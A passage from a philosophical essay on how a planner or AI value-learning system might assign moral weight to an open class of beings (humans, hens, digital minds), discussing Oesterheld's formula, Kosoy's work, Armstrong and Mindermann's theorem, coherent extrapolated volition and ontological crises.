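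Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right if "perfect" means finding the best option in every case within a reasonable time, though some of the results rely on the unproven assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly. They also concern the worst cases, and real problems may have a simpler structure that makes them tractable. But Stenseke warns that a planner who assumes a simpler structure may get causes and effects wrong.

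Leaving the class of moral patients open adds little to these difficulties. The amount of computation grows mainly with the number of actions and the ways they interact, and new kinds of mind don't necessarily add to either. If the benefits of different projects add up and every project costs the same, the planner can sort the projects by value and fund them from the top until the money runs out. A computer can do this for a million projects in seconds, whether they help humans, hens or computer programs.

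## A formula that sums over every possible agent

The planner could try to avoid listing moral patients by writing a formula that takes the complete physical history of a world, computes what everything in it wants, and adds up how far the history satisfies those wants. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (*Synthese*, 2016). His formula is a version of preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences.

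Earlier formal work on utilitarianism, including Harsanyi's, starts with a list of agents and a utility function for each. Oesterheld objects that a purely physical world doesn't come with such a list. Someone has to say which objects are agents and what it means for a physical object to have a utility function.

### A world made of cells

Oesterheld replaces real physics with a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells and a rule for updating them. Each cell is in one of finitely many states, and the rule turns the present state of the whole grid into the next one. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, where each cell is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that travel, collide and build other patterns, and it is very hard to tell which patterns in a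 busy grid are agents. Oesterheld sees this as an advantage, because we can't rely on intuitions formed for our own surroundings.

A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at one time, and the formula treats every structure as a possible agent. With 100 cells there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 structures at each step, or about 10³⁰. In a grid large enough to hold a hen, one structure would be the hen, another the hen without her left foot, and another half of the hen and some of the floor.

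### Inferring what a structure wants

To find a structure's goals, Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is a structure at a particular time and u is a utility function that scores whole histories. The prior, P(u), is how plausible u is as a goal before anyone looks at the structure. The likelihood, P(s | u), is the chance that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put s there. Dividing by P(s) makes the resulting probabilities for all the goals add up to 1.

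Oesterheld accepts that a physical structure has no "true intentions" beyond its physics, so he asks what an imaginary person who chose that structure would have been trying to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested predicting what things do by assuming that they pursue goals rationally. Oesterheld does the reverse and infers goals from the structure.

Suppose there are only three possible goals, u₁, u₂ and indifference.

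| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| u₂ | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.11 |
| Indifferent | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.02 |

The third column adds up to 0.115. Dividing each entry by this total gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the structure. A goal gets a high posterior only if the structure is unusually well suited to it. Disorder, for example, increases almost regardless of what is in the world. Someone who wanted more of it could have picked nearly any structure, so no particular structure is much evidence of that goal.

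The structure's welfare in a history is the average of the goals' scores for that history, weighted by the posteriors. Suppose history X scores 1 on u₁ and 0 on u₂, history Y scores 0.7 on u₁ and 1 on u₂, and both score 0 on indifference. The structure's welfare is then 0.87 in X and 0.72 in Y.

### The triple sum

The value of a history h is the total of these welfares:

V(h) = Σₜ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s at t) × u(h)

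The first sum runs over all times, the second over all structures that exist at each time, and the third over all possible utility functions. The formula sets no condition for being a moral patient because the sums include every structure. Inert structures are supposed to have no effect on the result, even though no rule excludes them. Their most probable goal should be indifference, which a utility function expresses by giving every history the same number, so that it favours none of them.

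But the constant still matters when the planner's choice affects which agents exist. Suppose she can turn an inert patch into an agent, and the resulting history satisfies the agent's goals to degree 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If indifference has the constant value 0, the patch's contribution rises from 0 to 0.4 and the world gets better, but if the constant is 0.5, the contribution falls to 0.4 and the world gets worse. The constant plays the same role as the critical level in population axiology, and the planner has to choose it on moral grounds.

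### Solomonoff's prior

Oesterheld suggests taking the priors from Ray Solomonoff's formal version of Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. The prior of a utility function is the chance that random bits, fed to a computer as its program, turn out to be a program for that function. A particular 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about 1 in a million, so functions with short programs get most of the probability.

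No program can compute this prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an answer, which is the halting problem again. The planner can approximate it by running all programs in parallel for longer and longer, adding each program's share when it produces an answer. Her estimate rises towards the true value, but she never learns how much is missing, since a short program that has run for years might still finish. Each posterior is a fraction, and her estimates of its numerator and denominator both keep rising, so her estimate of the posterior can go down as well as up.

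Solomonoff's prior also gives probability zero to every uncomputable utility function. This helps Oesterheld because the remaining functions can be put in a numbered list, and a sum can't converge if it has too many non-zero terms to list this way. But a being who cares that nobody is *ever* tormented may have an uncomputable utility function, as the previous section showed. The formula could assign this being only computable substitutes, such as caring that nobody is tormented in the next trillion years.

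The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Suppose u₂ is simpler than u₁ in another language, which swaps their priors in the table. The posteriors become about 0.65 for u₁, 0.32 for u₂ and 0.03 for indifference. The structure's welfare is now 0.65 in history X and 0.77 in history Y, so the ranking reverses even though nothing in either world has changed.

The usual reply is that switching languages can change a prior only by a limited factor, because you can put a translator in front of any program written in the other language. A 20-bit translator limits the factor to about a million. This hardly matters for predicting the weather, since enough data will outweigh any fixed factor. But the planner's only evidence about a structure's goals is the structure itself. If it serves two goals equally well, the choice between them depends entirely on the language.

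### Defects that Oesterheld concedes

Oesterheld calls the formula "incomputable in theory and practice". Applying it to the real world would also require translating it from cells into physics, then gathering information about every particle. Calculating the likelihoods requires a theory of what a rational chooser would do, and philosophers still disagree about that.

He doesn't solve the earlier problem of choosing between u and 2u when adding different individuals' utilities. He either sets it aside or hopes that using one procedure for every structure is fair enough.

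The sums may also have no definite value. If a world lasts forever and contains one satisfied agent at every step, the total grows without limit. In other cases the total depends on the order of addition. Suppose infinitely many structures have welfare 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Adding them in that order gives about 0.69. Repeatedly adding one positive number and then two negative ones gives about 0.35, even though both orders include every structure exactly once. Unlike times, structures scattered across a grid have no natural order in which to add them.

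Oesterheld's partial remedy is to compare two histories term by term and add up the differences, much like the earlier rule of adding everyone's gains and losses. Where this gives no answer, he says the two histories are arguably incomparable or roughly equally good.

His last worry is that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison. The formula's uncomputability makes this hard to check.

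### A version that a computer could run

Some of these defects disappear if the planner makes everything finite. She could take a grid of 100 cells that lasts 1,000 steps and consider only utility functions computed by programs of up to 20 bits. Each program gets a million steps to return a number between 0 and 1, and she ignores any that fail. Each extra bit halves a program's prior.

There are about 2 million programs of that length, so the triple sum has up to about 3 × 10³⁹ terms. Once she has chosen a precise rule for the imaginary chooser, a program can compute every term. A finite sum can't diverge, and the order of its terms makes no difference. The calculation is too slow to be practical, but she could speed it up by considering only small, connected structures.

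The priors still depend on the programming language. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 stops them from growing without limit, but it puts a thermostat and a person on the same scale, which has the results Shulman and Bostrom objected to. The cutoffs are arbitrary too. The formula excludes everything after step 1,000, and if a being's only goal needs a 21-bit program, the formula credits it with other goals or with none.

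Overlapping structures cause a further problem. The structure in the table could be enlarged to include a neighbouring cell that makes no difference to any of the three goals. The chooser would set this cell to alive or dead at random, which halves all the likelihoods but leaves the posteriors unchanged. The enlarged structure therefore has the same welfare as the original, and the formula counts both. With ten such cells, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the same agent. A being whose surroundings don't matter to it would count far more than an identical being surrounded by things it cares about, which is absurd. The planner could count only one structure from each overlapping group, but she would then need a rule for where an agent ends, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

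Uncomputability is one of the easier defects to remove. Most of the remaining defects are places where the formula is underspecified, and to fill them in the planner has to make moral choices that a computer can't make for her.

### Stones that want to stay put

The finite version also lets us test whether inert structures come out as indifferent. Suppose only one in a million patterns on some patch of cells would stay unchanged. An agent that wanted the patch never to change would choose only from those patterns, while an indifferent agent would choose at random from all of them. Any given stable pattern is therefore a million times as likely under the first goal. Even if that goal's prior is only a thousandth of the prior for indifference, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1 that the pattern "wants" to stay unchanged rather than being indifferent.

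On these assumptions, each of the world's many stones is a satisfied agent, and breaking one frustrates a preference. The planner could require a structure to achieve its goal in many different surroundings. This would fit Oesterheld's informal starting point, which was to put an odd organism into various environments and see what it does to them. The requirement would rule out fragile patterns, but a boulder would probably meet it.

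niplav (2023) raises the same difficulty in an essay on preference utilitarianism. If behaviour alone settles what has preferences, then every physical system has them, and any system in equilibrium seems to have achieved them. niplav calls this "clearly nonsensical". Saying that we know an agent when we see one doesn't help much. Evolution looks rather like an agent that wants more DNA, but nobody thinks we should spend a large part of our resources on copying DNA molecules.

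niplav separates the question of which physical structures have preferences from the question of where exactly those preferences are. The second is hard even for humans, because nobody has identified the computation in a brain that constitutes a preference. We could go by what people choose, but someone who always chooses perfectly always has exactly what she wants. To say that any of her preferences are unfulfilled, we have to assume that she makes some mistakes. Oesterheld's chooser is only *approximately* rational, which leaves room for mistakes, but the results then depend on how many the planner allows.

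The formula also includes agents that don't exist yet, so the planner has a reason to create ones that are easy to satisfy. niplav imagines an agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible to exist. Each new copy would add an agent to the sum and make all the earlier copies better off. niplav suspects that the being with the strongest possible preference for existing might look like an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium. A preference utilitarian could accept that result, but few people who care about hens and humans would.

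### Wanting something and believing one has it

A planner who thinks only experiences matter would object that a preference can be satisfied without anyone noticing. In a 2018 preprint, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld changes the formula to meet this objection. He keeps the goals and their posteriors but replaces the actual history's score with the score one would expect given only the structure. The idea is that a brain carries traces of what its owner has learned, so what one could infer from the brain is a guide to what its owner believes.

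His example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read books and statistics about it, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her memories suggest that the environment is in a bad state. The new formula gives her low welfare, and would do so even if her sources were all wrong and the environment was thriving. In that case, the original formula would give her high welfare.

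People don't believe everything that one could infer from their brains, though. In Oesterheld's example, Bob knows enough about accident rates to work out that he has a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year, but he thinks he is a better driver than most and puts the chance at 0.0001%. He feels safer than the formula implies, so it underestimates his happiness.

The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, even though the joy of winning the lottery fades while the belief that one won remains. Giving more weight to recent changes in belief would require knowing which earlier physical structure was the same person. Giving more weight to what someone is currently thinking about would require the planner to tell which computations a structure is carrying out, which Oesterheld says is difficult. The hedonic version therefore has the problem of identifying beliefs as well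 as goals.

### Starting from one agent's values

In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy takes one agent's values as given and asks how to extend them to every possible universe, including those with unfamiliar physics. She represents each universe as an endless string of 0s and 1s, weights the strings by Solomonoff's prior, and requires the utility function to be bounded so that expected utilities are always finite.

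Her example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants as many gliders as possible. Gliders are small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. To extend this goal, she fixes a way of reading any string as a history of a grid. The new utility function rewards histories in which many cells obey the Game of Life rules and many of those cells contain gliders. An agent in our universe with this goal would look for anything running the Game of Life, perhaps a computer, and make gliders there.

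Kosoy thinks human values have a similar form, with an inborn model of people, emotions and relationships in place of the grid. Someone with such values would care about anything that has a simple translation into that model, such as biological humans and computer emulations of human brains. This works well for an open class, since nobody has to list the beings in advance. But it covers only beings that resemble something the agent already cares about, so a contented program with nothing like human emotions could be left out.

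Kosoy's utility functions have to be upper semicontinuous, which means that if a series of histories gets closer and closer to some history, their utilities can't stay above that history's utility by a fixed amount. This excludes the button example from the previous section, because pressing the button later and later gives histories that get closer to never pressing it, while their value stays high. It also removes the incentive to put off pressing the button forever. The planner's function for torment meets the condition even though it is uncomputable, because the history without torment scores higher than the histories that approach it.

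### Weighting experiences by how simple they are to describe

In the comments on her post, Kosoy and a critic discuss the effects of weighting parts of a universe by their simplicity. One can locate an experience by describing the laws of its universe and then giving its address in space and time. If its weight halves with every extra bit of this description, experiences at simple addresses count for more. Second number 10¹⁰⁰ of a universe has a short description, but most of the seconds near it take about 332 bits to specify, so they would count for almost nothing by comparison.

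Kosoy thinks some penalty for remote places is necessary, because without one our concern would go mostly to Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance in a vast enough universe. The critic agrees that we need a penalty but sees no strong argument for this one, and doubts that we should care more about a moment because it is easy to name. The critic suggests that simplicity might only limit how much a finite being *can* care about different parts of reality.

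For option C, simplicity weighting gives different answers depending on how one describes the copies. If each of the 10,000 copies is described by its position in space, and all the positions are equally complex, the copies together weigh 10,000 times as much as one. If the shortest description is "copy number 4,812 in this data centre", each copy needs about 13 more bits than a single copy would, so together they weigh about as much as one.

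Heyman (2021), in *Information Utilitarianism*, gives rich experiences more weight than simple ones because they take longer to describe, whereas weighting by simplicity favours shorter descriptions. He worries that a superintelligent utilitarian might design one optimally happy being and fill the universe with copies of it. To avoid this, he proposes measuring happiness by the joint information in all happy experiences, roughly the length of the shortest program that describes them all together. *Hamlet* and a version in which the prince is called Bob contain hardly more information together than either does alone. Likewise, 10,000 identical happy lives are worth little more than one.

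Heyman's proposal makes variety valuable in itself, but it gives up separability. If distant aliens have already had experiences just like those of the hens in option B, then helping the hens is worth almost nothing, and the planner cannot know whether this is the case. If suffering worked the same way, tormenting a second identical copy would do almost no further harm, which is very hard to believe. The length of the shortest description is also uncomputable, so this measure of happiness is no easier to calculate than Oesterheld's.

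### Which computations a universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel attach value to the computations a universe runs instead of to its physical states. An agent that wants paperclips might find that the best description of the world is in terms of quantum fields and includes no paperclips. If its values are about computations, it can keep them whichever physics turns out to be true.

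Kosoy and Appel say that a universe runs a computation if something physical depends on the result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 post by Ogren, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If someone types it into a working calculator, the display fits only one answer, so the universe has run the computation. If the whole history of the universe would fit an answer of 16 just as well as 42, nothing in the universe has run it. To apply this test, an agent has to treat the answer as uncertain even though mathematics settles it. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the option whose worst expected result across the set is best.

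This approach is a more promising way to locate a mind than adding up 10³⁰ overlapping structures. The planner doesn't have to draw a line around the hen, because something in the universe only needs to depend on the hen's computation. The theory records whether a computation runs, not how often, so 10,000 copies with identical inputs would seem to count as one.

The original version had a serious flaw for the planner's purposes, because it could establish that a universe runs a computation but never that it doesn't. A closer look at the physics might always reveal more computations. Kosoy and Appel showed that such agents must follow a monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself can do no harm. A planner who followed the principle couldn't rank a world with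 a tormented hen below the same world without her. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing, but one response they considered was to accept it.

Ogren removes the principle by using a different test, which can also conclude that a computation isn't running. However, when an agent's beliefs become more precise, the new test can add possibilities that it had previously excluded, which shouldn't happen. Ogren works with finite sets but expects the results to extend to infinite ones. He leaves it to future research to prove that some test of this kind is the only correct one.

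The theory fits well with the worry that a program might create a mind while predicting it. An agent can use rough methods to narrow down how a person would react without running the full computation of that person. The person would come into existence only if the agent worked out the reaction in exact detail, which an agent that cared about the person could avoid.

The formula doesn't settle which computations are moral patients. For human values, Kosoy and Appel imagine a function based on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, so new kinds of mind count only if that theory covers them. They also leave open whether which computations a universe runs is an objective fact, because the answer seems to depend partly on what the agent applying the test already knows. If it isn't, two agents could agree about the position of every particle and still disagree about whether a suffering mind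 exists.

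## Learning the function and extending it to new kinds of minds

The planner might not have to write the function herself. In value learning, a computer infers what an AI system should aim at from evidence such as people's choices, judgements or feedback. Nobody can give an exact rule for telling a hen from a duck in a photograph, but a program can learn to do it from labelled examples. Perhaps a program could also learn how much beings matter from millions of human judgements about humans and hens, and then apply what it learned to minds nobody has met.

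Learning might help if a utility function exists but nobody knows its values, though not if no function fits the ranking, as Eckersley argues in discussing the impossibility theorems.

### Two functions that agree about every hen

Suppose the program finishes learning with a value of 0.332 for w. At least two functions fit all its data. Both count a human's range as 1 and a hen's as 0.332, so they assign the same value to any option that involves only humans and hens. But the first gives each copy in option C a weight of 0, and the second gives it a weight of 1, so option C is worth 0 under the first and 1,000 under the second. Option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 33.2 under both, so the first function ranks C last and the second ranks it first.

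Both functions would fit another million judgements about hens equally well, so by Bayes' theorem those judgements wouldn't change the ratio of the functions' probabilities. If the program gives the second function a probability of p and the first function the rest, option C is worth 1,000p on average, which is more than option B once p is above about 3.3%. So whether the planner funds the hens or the copies depends on a probability that data about humans and hens can't change.

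She could ask people about the copies too. If they agreed, that would settle v for this program, but an open class can always contain another kind of mind that nobody asked about. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of judgements but assign different values to some being those judgements don't cover.

All learning from finite data has this gap. Astronomers predict eclipses despite it, and they can check each prediction on a known date. If v is wrong, there may never be an event that reveals the mistake. The copies might complain, but she was supposed to use the function partly to decide whether their complaints are evidence of anything.

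She could also tell the program to prefer simpler functions. "Everything that feels pain counts" is shorter than "everything that feels pain counts, except programs", so this preference seems to favour the second function. But the length of a rule depends on the language it's written in, as with Oesterheld's priors, and being short doesn't make a rule morally better. Preferring simplicity also fails in a more surprising way when the evidence is behaviour.

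### Separating values from mistakes

A hypothetical shopper, Maria, buys eggs from caged hens whenever they are cheaper, but footage of the cages upsets her. Maybe she gives the hens' welfare some weight but forgets about them at the shop, or maybe she gives it none and is just squeamish.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a decision procedure, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

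Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. The proof takes one line, because for any behaviour there is a decision procedure that produces it whatever the rewards are. More observation doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. An earlier result by Everitt and colleagues implies that not knowing the reward function can lead to bad outcomes. Whatever an AI system does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

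The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to Maria, they are:

- Maria wants nothing, and her decision procedure simply produces whatever she does.
- Maria wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she is perfectly rational.
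- Maria wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action available.

No explanation of Maria's behaviour can be much shorter than a description of it, because the behaviour follows from the explanation. These three explanations are hardly longer than the description. A sensible explanation probably needs to be longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include facts like these. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative arguments that a sensible explanation must be longer, and they present the claim as a conjecture.

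They do prove that simplicity isn't enough to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. One explanation of Maria's behaviour is that she cares about hens and shops carelessly. Another reverses all her rewards, so that she wants hens to suffer, and also reverses her decision procedure, so that she works against her own aims. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second is longer only by the equivalent of two minus signs. A learner that relied on behaviour and simplicity couldn't tell whether Maria's w was positive or negative.

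Nobody would believe this about Maria. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs didn't come from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and suggest building them into the learner. A common one is that people choose better options more often but make random errors. This assumption fails when someone repeats the same error. If Maria forgets the hens every week, the learner will infer that she doesn't care about them. They cite a promising attempt to start from this assumption and then adjust the model to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

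Asking Maria what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are part of her behaviour. The learner still has to make the reasonable assumption that she means what she says. People's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a study of Allais's gambles, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

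For humans, common sense can probably supply most of the assumptions. It is less reliable for a hen that stays in a cage with the door open, since she might like the cage or be afraid of the yard. For an unfamiliar program, we have hardly any shared assumptions to build in. The theorems concern behaviour, so they don't rule out evidence from inside a mind, and engineers could read the code of the copies in option C. But someone would still have to decide what makes one part of the code a value and another a habit. Oesterheld's roughly rational chooser, from the previous section, is an assumption of this kind.

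### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI system that includes a way of correcting for mistakes. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

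Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. The system would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act on the wishes people shared. In Maria's case, it would predict what she would buy after seeing the cages, thinking about them and becoming the sort of person she hopes to be. This selects one reading of her behaviour, but only because somebody has decided which changes to Maria count as corrections.

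Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. The system would then look for agreement, but not by majority vote, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop rather than guess.

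CEV therefore might not give the planner a complete ranking. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of people who agree that they don't want an AI system to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. On this account, the system should prevent the paperclip outcome and leave pizza toppings alone. If extrapolated humans disagreed about the copies in option C as they do about pizza, CEV would leave v undetermined.

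The original proposal extrapolates only humans who exist now. Hens matter in it only as much as those humans, once extrapolated, would care about them.

### Giving every sentient being a say

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret compares extrapolating only humans' values to extrapolating only men's, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the system. Perhaps all men would want to treat women fairly after enough reflection, but few people would accept that as a reason to leave women out. Moret thinks the same reasoning applies to leaving out animals and digital minds.

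The alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, aims at what all sentient beings would agree they want in more ideal circumstances. It includes any being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. It would therefore include the hens in option B, and also the copies in option C unless the chance that they feel anything was negligible.

A hen can't state her preferences, let alone say what she would want after years of reflection. Humans don't know what they would want under ideal conditions either. Moret proposes that the system build a detailed model of each mind and apply any mental improvements to the model, leaving the hen unchanged. Every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones, so the system could start from those desires.

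Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be. A squirrel that has considered every moral argument has so little in common with a real one that many of its wishes might come from how engineers designed its improvements. Yudkowsky's measure of distance suggests a partial solution. He wants distant extrapolations to lose their power to demand things faster than their power to object. Under that rule, the extrapolated squirrel could still veto a plan that would torment squirrels, but it would have little influence over what humans should build.

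The system acts on the wishes of the beings that exist when it acts. If its action creates new beings, it adds their wishes before it acts again. Moret rejects the more obvious rule, which is to satisfy everyone who would exist after the action. Under that rule, the system could create a trillion digital minds that want only to see the colour blue, show it to them, and ignore everyone else. Under Moret's rule, the beings who already exist decide whether to create such minds, knowing that any newcomers will have a say later.

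That knowledge protects against an accidental takeover, but it may encourage a deliberate one. A group that expects to be outnumbered could favour creating minds that share its wishes, since those minds would count once they exist. The rule also wouldn't count suffering minds before they exist, even if existing beings want something that would create them, such as simulations of the past. Moret expects that once these minds exist, the system would almost certainly prevent the astronomical suffering, because the victims would oppose it so strongly.

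The timing rule would also give the planner a procedure that produces a new function each time somebody is created, rather than one function over every possible moral patient. Two of these functions could rank the same pair of worlds in opposite orders. Beings who never exist would have no say in any of them. Whether it is good to add happy lives to a world, which total and average views answer differently, would become a question about what existing beings want.

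### Whether humans can speak for everyone else

Yudkowsky thinks human wishes might protect animals without giving animals a say. According to Arbital, most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for people in other ways, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Stuart Russell has argued similarly that human preferences already include animal welfare.

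Moret replies that we can't rely on this, because humans have caused animals immense suffering for the taste of their meat, and tend to care more about beings similar to themselves. Digital minds are at particular risk, since they may be cheap to copy and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering. Arbital's argument works best when harming animals brings people almost no benefit. It works less well if many people want something that causes suffering as a side effect. For example, people who love nature might want to spread wildlife to other planets, and Moret thinks those animals' lives might contain more suffering than happiness.

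Giving power to strongly motivated minorities can also backfire. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a method of negotiating between people's wishes in which everyone starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator and then bargains for something better. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the starting position is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of the other 99%. They would rather have nothing, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that negotiations shouldn't start from that position.

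An objection to Moret's version is that very different minds might outvote humans. Yudkowsky worries that including animals could have results we wouldn't like, and predators might want to continue hunting. Moret answers that the wishes of the prey count too, and that the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have. That is a good reason not to expect a future full of suffering, but it doesn't show that humans would keep anything else they value. By the earlier estimate of 10¹⁹ insects, there are more than a billion for every human, and if even a small fraction of them counted equally with humans, human wishes would hardly matter. Weighting insects by welfare range would require already knowing the values of w and v that the planner hoped to learn.

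Moret also responds to the charge that it would be undemocratic, or in Yudkowsky's word "jerkish", to include animals when most people wouldn't vote for it. Moret argues that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented, including those who can't vote. Moret adds that if people in an earlier century had decided whom to include by what felt acceptable at the time, they would have left out many powerless humans.

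A more basic objection is that both versions assume an answer to who counts. Moret accepts this and argues that designers can't avoid choosing whose interests the system includes, how it identifies them and how it combines them. Leaving the choice to extrapolated humans still means choosing to start with humans. A system that started with humans might later add hens, and one that started with humans, hens and programs might later add something else.

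But whether to require sentience is also contested. That requirement would exclude the agent that planned a Valentine's Day party if it feels nothing, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think its life could go well or badly. Moret argues that we should include doubtful cases because some chance of harm is worse than none. But in a system that combines everyone's wishes, counting the apparent wishes of a being that feels nothing reduces the influence of beings that do feel.

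Moret doesn't claim that engineers should definitely build the sentientist version, because it carries risks. A system that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to notice their suffering. A sign error might make the system aim at the opposite of what everyone wants. People who strongly preferred the human version might react in ways that left animals worse off than if nobody had tried to build the sentientist one.

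### When the learner's categories change

Even a learner with the right values for humans and hens could lose them when its ontology, or model of what the world contains, changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Like the agent that wants paperclips in a world of quantum fields, a machine with a goal about temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, may lose that goal when it adopts quantum theory.

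De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into states of the old one and assign it the utility of those states. In his test case, a machine's model describes a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searches for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions about how the machine moves and what it detects match as closely as possible.

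| New cell | Old cell it translates to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one, so the machine goes there, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in old cell 3, new cell 4 would be worth 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5. The 0.5 comes only from how the two corridors line up, since nobody judged that standing in that middle cell was half as good.

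De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and the same inputs and outputs, and it takes too much computation for large ones. Another concern is that it matches states that lead to similar predictions, but beings that behave alike can have very different feelings. A program that begs for help might translate to a human in distress, and a silent one to a piece of furniture, regardless of what either program feels.

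AI safety researchers call a related problem "model splintering", where a concept that worked well in a simple model breaks up into several in a more detailed one. Suppose a learner scores an animal in pain as −1. In every hen it has seen, three things went together: nerve signals from an injury, behaviour such as limping, and an inner state that dominates the animal's attention and that it would give up a lot to end. Then the learner encounters a digital mind that has only the inner state, because it has no body and no way to communicate.

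| Case | Nerve signals | Behaviour | Inner state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy hen | no | no | no | 0 |
| Injured hen | yes | yes | yes | −1 |
| Silent digital mind | no | no | yes | −c |

The rule will be right about both hens if the learner gives the three features any weights a, b and c that add up to 1. The digital mind's score is −c. With c = 0 its state doesn't matter, and with c = 1 its state is as bad as the injured hen's pain. The weights could also be 2, 0 and −1, which still gives the injured hen a score of −1 but gives the digital mind a score of +1, as if its suffering were good.

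A few unusual human cases can narrow this down more than many ordinary ones. A patient who is paralysed but awake during surgery has the nerve signals and the inner state but can't move. If that is as bad as ordinary pain, then a + c = 1, so b = 0. A patient under full anaesthesia still has nerve signals from the injury but not the inner state. If that isn't bad at all, then a = 0. That leaves c = 1, so the digital mind's state is as bad as the hen's.

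However, the inner state occurred in living brain tissue in all of these cases. If the learner adds living tissue to its list of features, the concept splinters again, because "inner state" and "inner state in living tissue" fit all the human and hen evidence equally well. The planner's first two functions differ in this same way, and no evidence from humans or hens can show which is correct.

A sensible learner would look for such splits and become cautious when it found one. It can ask people if they have a clear view that it has missed, but if they are unsure, more questions won't help, and somebody has to decide how to extend the concept. Not every discovery causes a split. For example, learning that some hens are brown gives nobody a reason to revise their views about pain.

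One could also argue that the planner doesn't need a function for every possible mind. People extend their moral concepts as new cases arise, and a learner could do the same for the minds it meets. This seems a more realistic aim, but the result may depend on the order in which the learner meets them. If it first meets a robot that limps and cries out, and people say that the robot counts morally, it might decide that behaviour is what matters and later ignore the silent digital mind. If it had met the silent mind first, it might have decided that the inner state is what matters and later ignored the robot.

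### How current language models treat animals

Large language models already embody a sort of learned answer, since they acquire dispositions towards animals from human text and further training. An early design for measuring these dispositions, *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024), combined 24 question templates, eight perspectives and two scoring guidelines with a list of animals that included cows, dogs and ants. Its list of models included Claude 2.1 and a version of GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced.

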